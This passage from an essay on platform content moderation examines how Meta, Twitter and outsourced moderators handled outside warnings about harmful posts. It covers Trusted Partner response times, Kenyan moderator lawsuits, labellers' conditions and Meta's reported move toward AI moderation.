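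Partners who got quick answers often bypassed the channel by messaging someone they knew on WhatsApp or Signal. When one partner read about layoffs at Meta, it thought of writing to Zuckerberg to say "please do not fire this man!"

Meta replied that the experiences of a small sample did not give a full or accurate picture. It said it generally expected to deal with reports in one to five days, prioritized reports of imminent harm and did not use automation to assess partners' reports. It blamed earlier delays on the pandemic. Meta's objection to the sample is fair, since Internews could recruit only partners it knew, and dissatisfied ones may have been more willing to talk. But Meta had refused to tell the other partners about the review, and it would not disclose its average response times.

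It did publish such figures later. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) compares the second quarters of 2022 and 2024.

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items sent to the team that writes the rules | over 40 | over 600 |

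A median of about a day seems to contradict Internews, but both accounts can be true. If 31% of cases take longer than five days and the delays are independent, the chance that a partner with ten cases has at least one such delay is

1 − 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.98.

Nearly every partner would therefore have experienced a delay, even though most cases moved fast. Meta called the bad experiences "outliers", but in 2022 they were almost a third of cases. The figures don't show how long the slow cases took, and Meta groups the figures by continent, so nobody can use them to compare Ethiopia with Ukraine.

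The last row matters most for reverse tutelage because a report that reaches the policy team may teach Meta that a rule is wrong, while a report of a post that clearly breaks a rule helps Meta enforce it. About 1.2% of items reached the policy team in 2024, up from 0.3%.

Meta published these numbers because its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its content decisions, had asked for an assessment. The request arose from a video of people breaking into a police station in Haiti to attack a prisoner. A partner reported the video 11 days after someone posted it, and Meta took eight more days to remove it. The Board decided that by then the video was worth keeping up as news. Internews had asked for much the same figures in June 2022, but Meta refused. Meta considers itself obliged to respond to the Board's recommendations but not to partners' questions.

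The programme still exists. Meta (2026) says in its human rights report for 2025 that partners' work led it to remove more than 60,000 items that year. Partners in the Democratic Republic of Congo warned of growing violence in the east, and Meta says they led it to designate a crisis there, which lets it use emergency measures. This documents a reason for the decision, but the account is Meta's own, and the company had been watching the conflict since 2021. Delays may also continue. DRF (2026), a digital rights group, told the Oversight Board that companies and even trusted partners often give low priority to old abuse that resurfaces.

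### Twitter dismisses its advisers

Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 to get advice on hate speech, child exploitation, suicide and other dangers. It had about 100 member organisations. Patricia Cartes, who set it up, said they could tell the company how a new policy or product might affect their communities.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 8 December three members of its Trust and Safety Council resigned, saying that users' safety was declining. Musk accused them of having refused to act on child exploitation, and strangers then attacked them online. *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022) reports that the rest of the council was due to meet Twitter's staff on 12 December. Shortly before the meeting, the company dissolved the council by email, saying it was "not the best structure" for bringing in outside views.

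Musk had blamed members of Twitter's Trust and Safety Council for decisions they had no power to make. Sixteen members wrote in a *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022) that they had never decided what happened to a post or an account, and that nobody had consulted the full council since the company was sold.

A new owner may reasonably want different advisers. But the council had no contract or vote that survived the sale, so after six years of giving advice it had no right even to a final meeting. Arnstein would have called this arrangement placation at best. The abuse also gave other organisations a reason to hesitate before advising a company in public.

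### People who moderate and label

Moderators and data labellers often see a failure before any user reports it, because they read the worst material all day. They also work for the company, at least indirectly, so speaking up should be easy for them.

The reviewers of Burmese posts show why it isn't. Most worked in Kuala Lumpur on an operation codenamed Project Honey Badger, which Facebook had outsourced to the consultancy Accenture. Temporary staffing agencies often employed them, on one-year renewable contracts that forbade them to name Facebook as the client. Former monitors told Reuters that they had often judged 1,000 or more items a day. Over eight hours, that leaves

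28,800 seconds ÷ 1,000 ≈ 29 seconds

for each. Earlier, in Manila, reviewers who spoke no Burmese had handled posts from Myanmar. "I don't know the language," they would write, and leave the problem to Facebook.

Facebook said it set no quota and used outside firms because they were good at building such teams quickly. Accenture said confidentiality protected its staff and clients. Threats against moderators are a danger, so there is a case for keeping their names secret. But that doesn't justify stopping a moderator from saying publicly that a company's rules fail in Burmese.

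Workers in Kenya took their complaints to court. Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing firm Sama, which dismissed him in 2019 after he tried to organise his colleagues. He broke a confidentiality agreement to talk about the work, and sued Sama and Meta in 2022. About 185 other moderators sued the next year, after Sama closed its moderation business. They said their dismissal was unlawful and that the next contractor had refused to hire them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could go ahead. By then, doctors had diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder.

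On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. In April 2025, unions from several countries launched a global alliance in Nairobi. Their main demands concern pay, secure contracts and mental health care.

The Data Workers' Inquiry goes beyond those demands by letting workers choose what to investigate. The project, led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, published its first studies in 2024, by 15 data workers from countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany. It paid them as researchers, and they reported in essays, films, podcasts and comics. One worker, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, had fled the war in Tigray and then moderated posts about it in Nairobi. Her study described colleagues with trauma and drug dependence. Like the lawsuits, most of the inquiry is about how the work affects workers.

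None of these warnings appears to have led a developer to change a model, although workers' labour changes models all the time. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama to label violent and sexual text, and used the labels to build a filter that became part of ChatGPT. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that the workers took home less than $2 an hour. It also described a labeller who asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify an ambiguous passage, but the document that *Time* saw recorded no reply.

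A question like that is useful to a developer because if one careful reader can't apply a definition, others will apply it inconsistently, and the filter will learn the inconsistency. Better pay might help indirectly, since a worker with a secure contract risks less by asking, but a company could raise wages and still not read the questions.

In another Kenyan case, the plaintiffs do seek changes to an AI system. In 2021 Facebook users in Ethiopia posted the name and whereabouts of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, along with false accusations. His son Abrham reported the posts. Gunmen killed Amare that November, and about a week later Facebook told his son that it had removed one of the posts. Abrham Meareg and others sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022. They want money for victims, more moderators and changes to the ranking software that, they argue, spreads hateful posts.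 In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case. If they win, a court could order Meta to make the kind of change Madden had the power only to recommend.

### Why a company might not act on a warning

In 2018 Facebook had 2.2 billion users and received millions of reports a week. Most reviewers cannot tell which reports come from people who understand a conflict. Meta says that partners' reports can also cause delays when they are unclear or do not follow its procedures, and that many concern borderline cases that several teams have to examine.

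This explains slow answers to ordinary users well, but it is less convincing for Trusted Partners, whose role is to pick out the important warnings. In 2023 Meta said it received about 1,000 reports a month from them and had more than 50 people working on the programme. That would be about 20 reports a month each if all 50 handled them. Many had other duties, and Meta wouldn't say how many worked on the programme full-time, but a company of its size could have hired more people.

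Competing reports are a harder problem. After riots in Mandalay in 2014, Myanmar's government also complained to Facebook, which offered to act on false news that the government reported by email. If Facebook had obeyed every warning from Myanmar, it would have taken orders from the state as well as from its critics. Meta therefore requires its partners to be independent of government control, and it checks their claims. It also has to avoid removing too much content. After the Oversight Board criticised one decision about Iran, Meta became more cautious about removing figurative threats.

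Facebook was right not to believe everyone, but between 2013 and 2015 a filmmaker, a researcher and an entrepreneur gave it much the same warning, which anyone who read Burmese could have checked. Unlike the audits of facial analysis software, their warnings contained no measurement that others could repeat. Reuters' collection of posts came closest to one, and Facebook admitted its failure the day after Reuters published it.

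Callan's experience points to a simpler fault, which is that nobody she reached was responsible for the answer. Outsourcing makes this worse, because a moderator's warning has to pass through an agency and a contractor before it reaches the company that writes the rules. Even a named recipient may have no duty to reply. German law created such a duty, and the European Union's Digital Services Act now makes platforms give priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers" approved by national regulators, but an organisation in Ethiopia can't apply to become one.

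The size of a market probably matters too, although Myanmar had 18 million users and few reviewers. The quick service Ukraine received suggests that attention from Western governments and newspapers matters at least as much.

Meta has since been cutting the staff who might read a warning. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* states that the company announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, some in teams that deal with abuse, and that reports in June said it planned to hand 90% of content moderation to AI. Today's models handle Burmese far better than Facebook's software did in 2017, so AI moderation could help people whose languages never had enough reviewers. The early signs are mixed. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta blamed system errors for restrictions that autumn on a US protest coalition, a Senate candidate in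 Florida and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. *Meta* (Ζώταλη, 2026), an article in HuffPost's Greek edition, reports that Meta's own employees have also warned of mistaken mass removals of accounts.

A president's campaign can get newspapers to report a mistake, but the Trusted Partners who got quick answers in 2023 mostly did so by messaging someone they knew at Meta. Each round of layoffs leaves them fewer people to message.
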